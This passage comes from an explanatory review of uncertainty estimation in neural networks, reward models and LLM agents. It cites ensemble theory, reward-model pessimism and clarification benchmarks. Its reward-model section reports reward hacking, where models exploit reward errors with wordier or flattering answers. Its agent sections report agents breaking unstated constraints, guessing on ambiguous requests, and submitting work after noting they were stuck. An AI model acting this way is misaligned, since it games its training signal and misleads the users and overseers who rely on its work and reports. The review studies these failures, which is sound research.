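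With a fair coin, the aleatoric score would instead rise toward one bit as evidence accumulated, while the epistemic score fell. The two scores should therefore move together mainly when most familiar inputs are unambiguous, as they are in ImageNet.

*JUCAL* illustrates the same problem with three classes. Some members of an ensemble are confident, others split their probability between two classes, and others split it among all three, so the ensemble is also uncertain about the amount of noise. The paper advises treating this disagreement simply as high epistemic uncertainty, although the formula would count much of it as aleatoric. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the problem also arises because the formula computes both scores from the same outputs. In their best-separated pair of scores, the two came from different parts of the network.

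### When ensembles agree without knowing

Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement can also be wrong by itself in two opposite situations, using the hidden bit J from the earlier example. In the noisy version, the system has never seen a label at X = 1, where the label matches J nine times in ten, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits.

In an ensemble that faithfully represented both possibilities, half the members would give the label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half would give it 0.1. But when J is unknown, the best prediction is 0.5, and training rewards each network for making it. Good training therefore brings every member to 0.5 and removes the disagreement that was supposed to reveal epistemic uncertainty. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the problem, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits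 early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits.

This result applies when the training objective has a single best solution and the networks reach it. Networks often have more weights than the data can determine, and then the opposite problem arises. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on one example with x = (1, 0). The example fixes w₁ but is unaffected by w₂, so w₂ keeps whatever random value it had at the start. If the starting values have variance α², the members' predictions for x = (0, 1) will also have variance α². Young proves the general version for linear models with more weights than examples:

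**ensemble variance at x = α² × squared length of the part of x that the training examples leave undetermined**

Engineers choose α, the scale of the starting values, to make training work, and it need not reflect anything about the world. If the real uncertainty about the undetermined weights has variance τ², the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, so doubling α quadruples the reported variance. In Young's simulations, the ensemble gave the right variance only where α equaled τ.

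In the linear case, though, the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, because the true variance is τ² times the same squared length. An alarm that flags the most uncertain 5% of inputs would therefore work, but a rule that subtracts the variance from a reward would fail because it needs the variance's actual size, not just the ranking.

Deep networks fall somewhere between Young's two cases, and the experiments used only artificial problems. But *JUCAL* supports the worry about training choices. It lists batch size, learning rate, regularization and initialization among the settings that change how much an ensemble's members disagree, and notes that engineers usually choose them for other reasons. Larger networks may add to the problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier findings of "epistemic collapse", in which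 the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks grow.

### Unusual inputs and unsure predictions

Li and colleagues object to all three kinds of detector because, they argue, a classifier trained only on familiar classes need not learn the features that set other things apart. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features for cats and dogs largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

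Entropy fails for a different reason. It measures uncertainty about which familiar class an image belongs to, and a familiar image can still be hard to classify. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and these had much higher entropy than the rest. Entropy-based scores barely distinguished them from images of classes outside ImageNet, with a probability of success of around 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also produce confident answers. Thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

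Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because enough familiar data will settle which model is right. The mutual-information term then goes to zero everywhere, including on unfamiliar inputs. Their simple Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting other images as its training set grew. Kendall and Gal's measurements are mixed. In their depth experiment, training on four times as many outdoor photographs reduced the epistemic variance on indoor scenes from 15.0 to 4.87, below the 7.73 that the smaller training set had given on familiar outdoor scenes. An alarm threshold set for the network with less data would have missed most of the warning signal from the network with more. In the street-scene experiment, however, the variance on indoor images rose slightly with more data.

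Estimating the density of familiar inputs does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, and it ranks an unfamiliar input as more unusual than a familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, assigns lower density to larger numbers and ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. The ideal detector would compare the input's likelihood under each distribution, which requires knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs.

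How damaging these errors are depends on what the uncertainty estimate is used for. If it is used to abstain whenever the system may be wrong, the system should abstain on an ambiguous photograph, even a familiar one. Abstaining there is a mistake only if the estimate is meant to detect inputs from a new distribution. A confident answer about something the system has never seen is an error for either purpose, and this kind of error matters most for safety.

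Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, had already argued that unfamiliarity deserves its own category, which they call *distributional uncertainty*. It comes from a mismatch between the training data and the input, whereas *data uncertainty* comes from noise and *model uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right parameters. They separate it because an engineer facing high distributional uncertainty should collect data from the new distribution, while more of the old data might be enough to reduce model uncertainty. Distributional uncertainty resembles Young's mechanism-reducible uncertainty, but Young defines his category by what would remove the uncertainty, and Malinin and Gales define theirs by the mismatch.

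The obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice. The approach works if developers can predict what kinds of unfamiliar input will turn up.

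### Optimizing against a reward model

Image classifiers mostly encounter unfamiliar inputs by chance, whereas training a language model against a reward model pushes it toward responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. If the errors are larger on responses unlike the training data, the highest-scoring response will usually be one of those.

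Hahami and colleagues describe *reward hacking*, or overoptimization. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising but stop agreeing with those of a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgment. The language model's answers may become wordier or more flattering without becoming more useful.

A common remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the reward where it is uncertain. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores. They can take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions or approximations of one formula:

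**pessimistic reward = −β ln E[ e^(−r/β) ]**

Here r is the uncertain reward, and E averages over the ensemble. The formula comes from a problem in which an adversary replaces the ensemble's distribution of rewards, p, with another distribution, Q. The adversary minimizes the average reward under Q plus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p, and the formula gives that minimum. When β is very large, the penalty keeps Q close to p, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

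The paper illustrates the formula with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspicious response highly while two score it low. If the eight give it a reward of 5 and the two give it 0, the mean and variance are both 4.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4 |
| Close to zero | 0 | No lower limit |

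The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large. At β = 0.25, it produces a reward of −4, lower than the score from any of the ten models, because the scores are far from normally distributed.

Uncertainty by itself doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues average over the uncertain reward without an adversary and derive a mirror-image formula, which raises the reward to μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed. Developers choose the pessimistic version because they expect optimization to exploit errors, and it reduced reward hacking in experiments the paper cites.

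Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty. Young's results show two ways it might not. The reward models may all have converged on the same mistake, in which case the penalty will be zero where the language model can exploit that mistake. If their disagreement instead comes from random starting values, its size is arbitrary, and so is the penalty. Developers can partly correct for this arbitrary size by tuning the penalty's strength, but Hahami and colleagues point out that an ensemble of five also estimates the variance with a typical error of about 71%.

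### Contested answers and unfamiliar ones

Now suppose that the ten scores come from ten annotators. Eight score a response at 5 and two score it at 0, and all of them would give the same scores next week. A reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards, like those in the work on hidden context, could learn this spread correctly from plenty of data. Because the ten numbers are the same as before, the pessimistic formula with β = 1 still returns 1.58.

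The response that divided the reward models was unfamiliar, and more human judgments of similar responses could bring the models together. More judgments of the contested response would only confirm the split. In an ensemble of reward models that each predict a mean and a variance, the two cases occupy different terms:

**total variance = variance of the models' means + average of the models' variances**

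An unfamiliar response should raise the first term, and a response that raters disagree about should raise the second, but a penalty on the total treats the two alike. An ensemble of ordinary reward models has no second term, because each model gives a response a single score. If the models are trained on enough comparisons, they agree on the score of a response that raters disagree about, so it incurs no penalty.

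Some developers penalize both kinds of uncertainty on purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators' ratings of the action vary. The method measures the two separately and lets the developer set how strongly each is penalized, but either one makes the system avoid the action. In simple grid worlds, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

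The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. That was reasonable in the experiments, where three simulated annotators supplied ratings that the method treated as noisy readings of a single reward. It is less reasonable when people disagree because they want different things. Training a system this way would favor an answer that everybody finds acceptable over one that most people find excellent and a few dislike, no matter how much data the system had.

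A developer may want to give weight to whichever criterion rates an answer poorly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did for jailbreak prompts by scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution. How much weight a poor rating deserves is a value judgment that more data cannot settle, whereas a penalty for unfamiliarity should shrink as the reward model learns. To apply one penalty without the other, a developer has to estimate the variance from conflicting criteria separately from the variance from unfamiliarity. Most of the methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for images.

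## Agents that can ask before they answer

A reward model has to score whatever response it is given, even an unfamiliar or contested one, but an agent with a poor input can gather more information before its next prediction. It can run a search, open a file or ask its user what she meant. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this ability undermines the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because the same uncertainty can fall under either one depending on whether the agent is still asking questions.

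### One conversation, changing labels

A user asks a chatbot, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" without naming a country. Suppose she is equally likely to mean any of four countries, and the film opened on a different date in each. The answer then has two bits of entropy, even for a chatbot that knows every release date.

If we treat the conversation so far as fixed, the two bits of uncertainty are aleatoric, because no predictor that reads only these words can do better. The entropy falls to zero if the user adds that she means Japan, but that is the entropy given a longer text. The uncertainty given the original text is unchanged, and Kirchhof and colleagues say that, on this view, its apparent reduction is a "paradoxical illusion."

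One can equally well call the uncertainty epistemic, because the chatbot, given the same prompt, could reduce it by asking the user which country she means. Once the chatbot decides to stop asking, the uncertainty is aleatoric again, at least until the chatbot thinks of another question.

| Conversation so far | What the chatbot will do next | Entropy of the date (bits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
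| The question alone | Answer | 2 | Aleatoric |
| The question alone | Ask which country | 2 | Epistemic |
| The question, and a reply that she doesn't know | Answer | 2 | Aleatoric |
| The question, and "Japan" | Answer | 0 | None needed |

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made the same argument about engineers who gather measurements, but Kirchhof and colleagues moved it to chatbots because it is harder to dismiss there. In a table of records, a new measurement adds a column, so the old and new inputs belong to different spaces and a change in aleatoric uncertainty is unsurprising. With a chatbot, every conversation is a string of text, so the input changes but the space of possible inputs stays the same. This makes it harder to attribute the new label to a redefinition of the problem.

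Defenders of the distinction already expect the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to change with the setting, which here includes the turn in the conversation and what the agent may do next. But that doesn't help the agent much, since it can't use the label to decide whether to ask about an uncertainty that counts as epistemic because the agent intends to ask about it.

The entropy formula gives no reason to ask either. As with the covered coin, well-trained models would all make the same uncertain prediction, so both bits count as aleatoric. Most deployed systems don't have an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployed language model is a single model, so the mutual-information term is automatically zero. The formula therefore counts even ignorance of a fact as noise.

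### Unclear tasks and missing facts

It is clear what the user wants to know about the film, but she has left out a fact on which the answer depends. Kirchhof and colleagues call this context underspecification. They distinguish it from task underspecification, where the agent doesn't know what it is supposed to do, and describe the effect of an unclear task by averaging over the possibilities:

**P(y | x) = Σₖ P(y | k) P(k | x)**

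Here x is the text so far, y is the next word and k is a task the user might have in mind. (The original version has an integral, since there may be infinitely many tasks.) Suppose someone pastes a paragraph of French into a chatbot without comment, and that 60% of people who do this want an English translation while 40% want corrections to the French. Even a chatbot that translates and proofreads perfectly should assign a probability of 0.6 to the right reply being in English, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the language alone.

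More training could improve both factors in the formula. The chatbot could become a better translator and learn that the split is 60/40 rather than 50/50. But it could not learn which of the two this user wants, because that uncertainty arises only when she sends the message. The same is true of the country in the film example, and Kirchhof and colleagues stress that even a knowledge base with the answer to every question would not help. An agent that could see the user's location might guess the country correctly, but it would do so by using more information about her, not a better model.

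Such gaps are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, were ambiguous. Users can usually clarify an unclear task by saying what they want, but they may not know a fact the agent needs. For example, a parent asking how much of a medicine to give a child knows what she wants to find out but may not know the child's weight.

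Asking a user also differs from active learning, because the reply helps with the current conversation but teaches the model nothing about release dates. The active-learning rule BALD would therefore assign the question no value.

Kirchhof and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. They accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful during training, especially for choosing which data to label. They also accept that asking questions may need no new theory when interactions are standardized. For example, a customer service agent filling in a form can learn which questions to ask from past conversations, by ordinary next-word prediction. But they caution that such an agent may copy the pattern blindly and ask for something the user has already told it, and that past conversations may not be good examples. They would like agents to explain in words what they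 are unsure about, but grant that a number is better when another program only has to compare it with a threshold.

### How often agents ask

Early results were poor. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, correctly told ambiguous questions from clear ones 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models have become far more capable since then, and the benchmarks of 2026 test agents that work through long tasks and can ask a question at any point.

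In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a detail only if asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, and the share of the altered details it asked about.

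| Model | Database tasks: all details given | Database tasks: must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks: all details given | Programming tasks: must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

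The success rates make the agents look worse than they are, because missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. A typical task has four gaps, so an agent that independently caught each one 61% of the time would catch all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps caught is the fairer measure, and on programming tasks no model caught even 40%.

Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An uncertainty estimate based on the request alone would miss most of what the agent needs to ask. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would not have helped in those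 cases, because the model had already identified the problem.

How a request is incomplete also matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. On tool-use tasks with two pieces of information missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 39% of the time when it could not ask questions and 81% when it could. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few. Vague wording could cause more trouble than an omission, because a phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong guess, whereas an obvious gap might have prompted a question.

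Unstated constraints are the hardest gaps for agents to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several versions of 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Some versions left out the goal, others the context (such as which data to use), and others the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected the constraints. Agents never received replies to their questions, so the last column estimates how much replies would have helped. Whenever an agent asked, the estimate substitutes that agent's results on the complete version of the task.

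| What was missing | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraints | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

An agent often stops to ask when it hasn't been given a goal, because it can't get far without one. If nobody has told it about a restriction, it can finish the job without meeting any obstacle, so it rarely asks and ends up breaking the rule. This limits any method that has the agent ask only when it is uncertain. Every plausible reading of the request may lead to the same confident action, and then both terms of the entropy formula are close to zero.

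How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model, which supplies its context and runs its tools. Huang and colleagues tried four such programs. Agents asked in 27% of the incomplete runs on average with one of them, compared with 9% to 11% with the others.

Agents told to ask about ambiguous requests often act without asking. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of office agents, instructed 11 models to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contained two emails from Alice with that subject. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, with rates from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 11% when the item in question stood alone and 76% when it was part of an email thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets.

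Agents can succeed by guessing, so success rates alone hide the problem. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while the request could still be read in at least two ways. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

Newer models don't seem to have solved this. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 computer tasks and found that average completion fell from 69% to 44% when simulated users put the tasks in their own words. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions agents asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out. Not asking questions explains only part of the loss. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what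 the user said and still got it wrong, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not restore its performance.

### Separate scores for the request and the action

Agents often report a single confidence score. A low score from a shopping agent could mean that the shop has many similar shirts, in which case the agent should search more carefully, or that the user never gave a size, in which case it should ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model report two numbers at each step.

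The model first rates its *request uncertainty* as 0 if the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then picks an action and gives its *action confidence*, its estimate of how likely the action is to move the task forward. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the model must ask for clarification. The method uses only prompt instructions because companies that sell access to models often hide the internal probabilities, and sampling several answers at every step would be slow and expensive.

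Matsnev compared this with two existing methods that use a single confidence score. ReAct+UE discards the score after each step, while Uncertainty-Aware Memory keeps it in the agent's history. Both also let the agent ask questions. He tested five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) on two benchmarks in which he had made half of the tasks incomplete. In WebShop-Clarification, he removed details such as color from shopping requests. In ALFWorld-Clarification, a simulated household, he removed the object or its destination, leaving requests like "put a mug somewhere".

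The measure is F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. The table shows averages over the five models and, for comparison, an agent that always asks.

| Method | F1, WebShop-Clarification | F1, ALFWorld-Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Uncertainty-Aware Memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |
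| Always ask | about 0.67 | about 0.67 |

On ALFWorld-Clarification, the new method improved F1 by 73% over ReAct+UE and by 36% over Uncertainty-Aware Memory. It scored highest with every model on WebShop-Clarification and with four of the five models on ALFWorld-Clarification.

The last row shows an agent that always asks. Because half the tasks are incomplete, it is right half the time and catches every incomplete task. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat its F1 score, with 0.76. F1 gives no credit for correctly staying silent, so accuracy is a useful check. The new method correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, about the same as random guessing.

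It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two scores. The new prompt tells the model to be meticulous about anything the request leaves open and requires it to ask above the threshold. Action confidence plays no part in that decision. The older prompts only tell the agent to ask if the goal is ambiguous. A fairer test would add the same warning and rule to a prompt with a single score.

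Matsnev reports several limits himself. Average success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with ReAct+UE to 27.8% with Uncertainty-Aware Memory and 27.0% with the new method. He attributes this to "capability dilution", in which the model reasons about whether the request is complete and neglects the task. Differences this small could be due to chance, but some individual drops were large. GPT-5.1's success on a benchmark of simulated websites fell from 32.1% with ReAct+UE to 19.2%. All three methods were also overconfident, and results depended on the threshold. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked on only 4% of the incomplete household tasks. The gaps in the requests were artificial, and any request for clarification revealed the full task, so the experiments did not test whether agents can ask a good question.

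Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to recognize incomplete requests, and several groups have done so. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They use separate rewards to train models when to ask and what to ask. The first reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and the second on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer.

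Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the model learned something general about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases overall, although the gaps it was tested on were in the instructions from the start.

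### Uncertainty that arises during the task

Lin and colleagues review 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and match each source of uncertainty to a response. They classify an underspecified instruction as aleatoric uncertainty and recommend asking for clarification. For missing knowledge, which they classify as epistemic, they recommend a search or handing the decision to a person. The advice is sensible, since a search can't reveal which country a user has in mind, and the user may not know a release date. But the paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, which fits an underspecified instruction poorly because one question can clarify it. In practice, the two labels indicate whether the user or another source has the missing information.

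Lin and colleagues add three sources of uncertainty that they think the two categories don't fully capture. Tools and websites may return outdated or contradictory results, which look like noise to the agent, but the agent can often reduce this noise by repeating the query or checking elsewhere. Agents may also rely on one another. An agent that accepts another's confident claim also takes on any uncertainty behind it, and agents with similar training may agree only because they share a mistake.

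The remaining source is the accumulation of errors over many steps. Even perfect estimates for each step don't determine how uncertain the whole task is. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a hidden fair coin shows heads and fail if it shows tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but the real chance of completing the task is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the agent's estimates for each step are still calibrated, but the real chance is zero.

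Lin and colleagues also measured how well agents predict their own success. At every step, an agent stated the probability that it would complete the task. Two models answered questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps, and two worked in the ALFWorld household, with a limit of 50. The table shows by how many percentage points the agents overestimated their chances early and late in a run. Negative numbers are underestimates.

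| Model and task | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the run, although the figure for Gemini rests on only 13 late steps. Most long runs fail, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this. On the household task, the step count predicted success better than the agents' own estimates did. It ranked a moment from a successful run above one from a failed run 76% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 53% and 29% for the estimates. On the question-answering task, Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than the step count did, while for Qwen2.5-32B there was no clear difference.

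In the household runs that included a mistake, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it had used up so many steps that no more than one run in ten succeeded. Both models had reported about 85% confidence in the mistaken action, so a rule to ask only when their confidence was low would probably not have produced a question in time.

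## Whether uncertainty that a question can remove needs its own category

A developer can list what the user might have meant and check whether the right answer depends on it, rather than rely on an agent's stated confidence. Several research groups now do this with much the same calculation, but some call the result aleatoric uncertainty and others give it a category of its own.

### Many readings for one model

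In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to use the entropy formula on language models without training several of them. They first gave one model different sets of worked examples in its prompt. This failed on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators have marked as ambiguous or clear, because the average aleatoric score was 0.13 for both kinds.

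They then varied the question instead of the model. A language model writes several clarifications of the prompt, each settling the ambiguity differently. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France. The model under test answers each clarified version several times, and the average over all versions is its prediction. The entropy of that prediction splits as follows:

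**total entropy = mutual information between answer and reading + average entropy of the answer once the reading is fixed**

This is the ensemble formula with readings in place of models, but Hou and colleagues swap the labels, calling the mutual information aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. Suppose the two countries are equally likely and the model gives the correct president of each with probability 1. There is then one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, and learning more about politics would not remove it. If the country is clear but the model splits its probability evenly between two names, the one bit is all in the remainder, and learning more about politics would remove it.

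The labels swap because an ensemble of models holds the input fixed, while an ensemble of clarifications holds the model fixed. Training is supposed to remove each model's ignorance, so any uncertainty that well-trained models share should be noise. If a model is still uncertain after a clarification, which is supposed to remove the ambiguity, the remaining uncertainty should be due to the model's ignorance.

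That last step assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks which face a fair coin will show on its next toss, the question is clear, and the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic although there is nothing to learn. They accept that this use of "epistemic" departs from the usual definition and focus on the aleatoric term. But the aleatoric label is awkward too, because they describe uncertainty from ambiguity as irreducible however well a model learns, and then propose reducing it by showing the user the possible readings and letting her choose.

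The method detected ambiguity much better than the alternatives. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 200 AmbigQA questions answered by GPT-3.5, the method's AUROC was 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4, while no existing method exceeded 0.55. It rose to 0.90 when Hou and colleagues supplied the annotators' own readings instead. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a fair result, since the dataset lists alternative readings only for questions that the annotators found ambiguous.

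*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same labels but replaces ordinary entropy with a version that treats answers of similar meaning as partly the same.

### Three terms instead of two

Vashurin and colleagues derive three terms from a prediction's expected loss, whereas Hou and colleagues have two. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Will my train be on time?" She is equally likely to mean the morning train, which is on time nine days in ten, or the evening train, which is on time one day in ten. The chatbot gives "yes" a probability of 0.7.

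Write p for the true probabilities given only her words, and q for the chatbot's prediction. Averaged over the two trains, the true probability of "yes" is 0.5. As before, the expected log loss is an entropy plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

**expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)**

The aleatoric part is the Bayes risk, H(p), which is one bit. The chatbot's misplaced confidence in "yes" adds 0.13 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

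Now let z be the user's intent, here the train she means, and let p_z be the true probabilities once z is known. Because p is the average of p_z over the possible intents, its entropy also splits in two:

**H(p) = E[ H(p_z) ] + E[ KL(p_z ‖ p) ]**

Whichever train she means, the outcome has 0.47 bits of entropy, since even the better predictions are wrong one day in ten. This is the *residual aleatoric uncertainty*. The other 0.53 bits are the *specification uncertainty*, the part of the expected loss that would disappear if the chatbot learned which train she meant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

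**expected loss = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic**

The derivation works for a family of losses, including squared error and the chance of a wrong guess. It assumes that clarifying the request does not change the set of possible answers, because otherwise the losses before and after could not be compared. It also assumes that the original wording adds no information once the intent is known.

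| Term | Log loss (bits) | Squared error | Chance of a wrong guess | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Abstain or accept the risk |
| Specification | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.4 | Ask |
| Epistemic | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 | Improve the model |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.5 | |

If the loss depends only on the guess, the chatbot's overconfidence doesn't increase the loss, because "yes" is as good a guess as "no". Asking reduces the loss more than improving the model does under all three losses.

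The specification term is how much an ideal predictor would gain from the user's reply, and a real one may gain less. A chatbot that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 whichever train the user means would have the same expected loss after the reply as before. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) accounts for this in its task, where a system should look for requests whose meaning is uncertain and which it could answer once the user had clarified them.

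The three terms also explain the error in the coin example. In Hou's formula, even a perfect predictor has a remainder whenever the outcome still depends on chance once the intent is known. Calling that remainder epistemic would lead a developer to try to improve a model that is already perfect. Vashurin and colleagues therefore rename Hou's mutual information term "specification uncertainty" and the remainder "residual aleatoric uncertainty". They accept the original labels only when the intent completely determines the outcome.

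### Detecting what a request leaves out

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so Vashurin and colleagues estimate the terms with an ensemble. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes five clarifications of each input, and every member of the ensemble answers each one. They estimate the residual term as the average entropy of a single member's answers to a single clarification. They estimate the specification term from the disagreement between a member's answers to different clarifications, and the epistemic term from the disagreement between members after averaging over clarifications.

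The estimates add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction, so they leave out any mistake that all the members share. If every member gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the train, the estimated total would be 0.88 bits instead of the true 1.13, and the epistemic term would be zero.

The researchers tested text questions with two datasets. For CoQAR-U, they took 1,000 passages, each with a question, and deleted the sentences that supported the answer. The score should be higher for a damaged passage than for an intact one. For AmbigQA, they used 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. They also checked whether each score predicted wrong answers on the intact passages and clear questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over three ensembles, two of fine-tuned Gemma models and one of four unrelated models. The last two rows show the standard entropy split, computed without clarifications.

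| Score | Damaged passages (CoQAR-U) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Wrong answers (CoQAR-U) | Wrong answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Standard aleatoric | 0.74–0.77 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.75–0.84 |
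| Standard epistemic | 0.60–0.71 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.53–0.72 | 0.58–0.70 |

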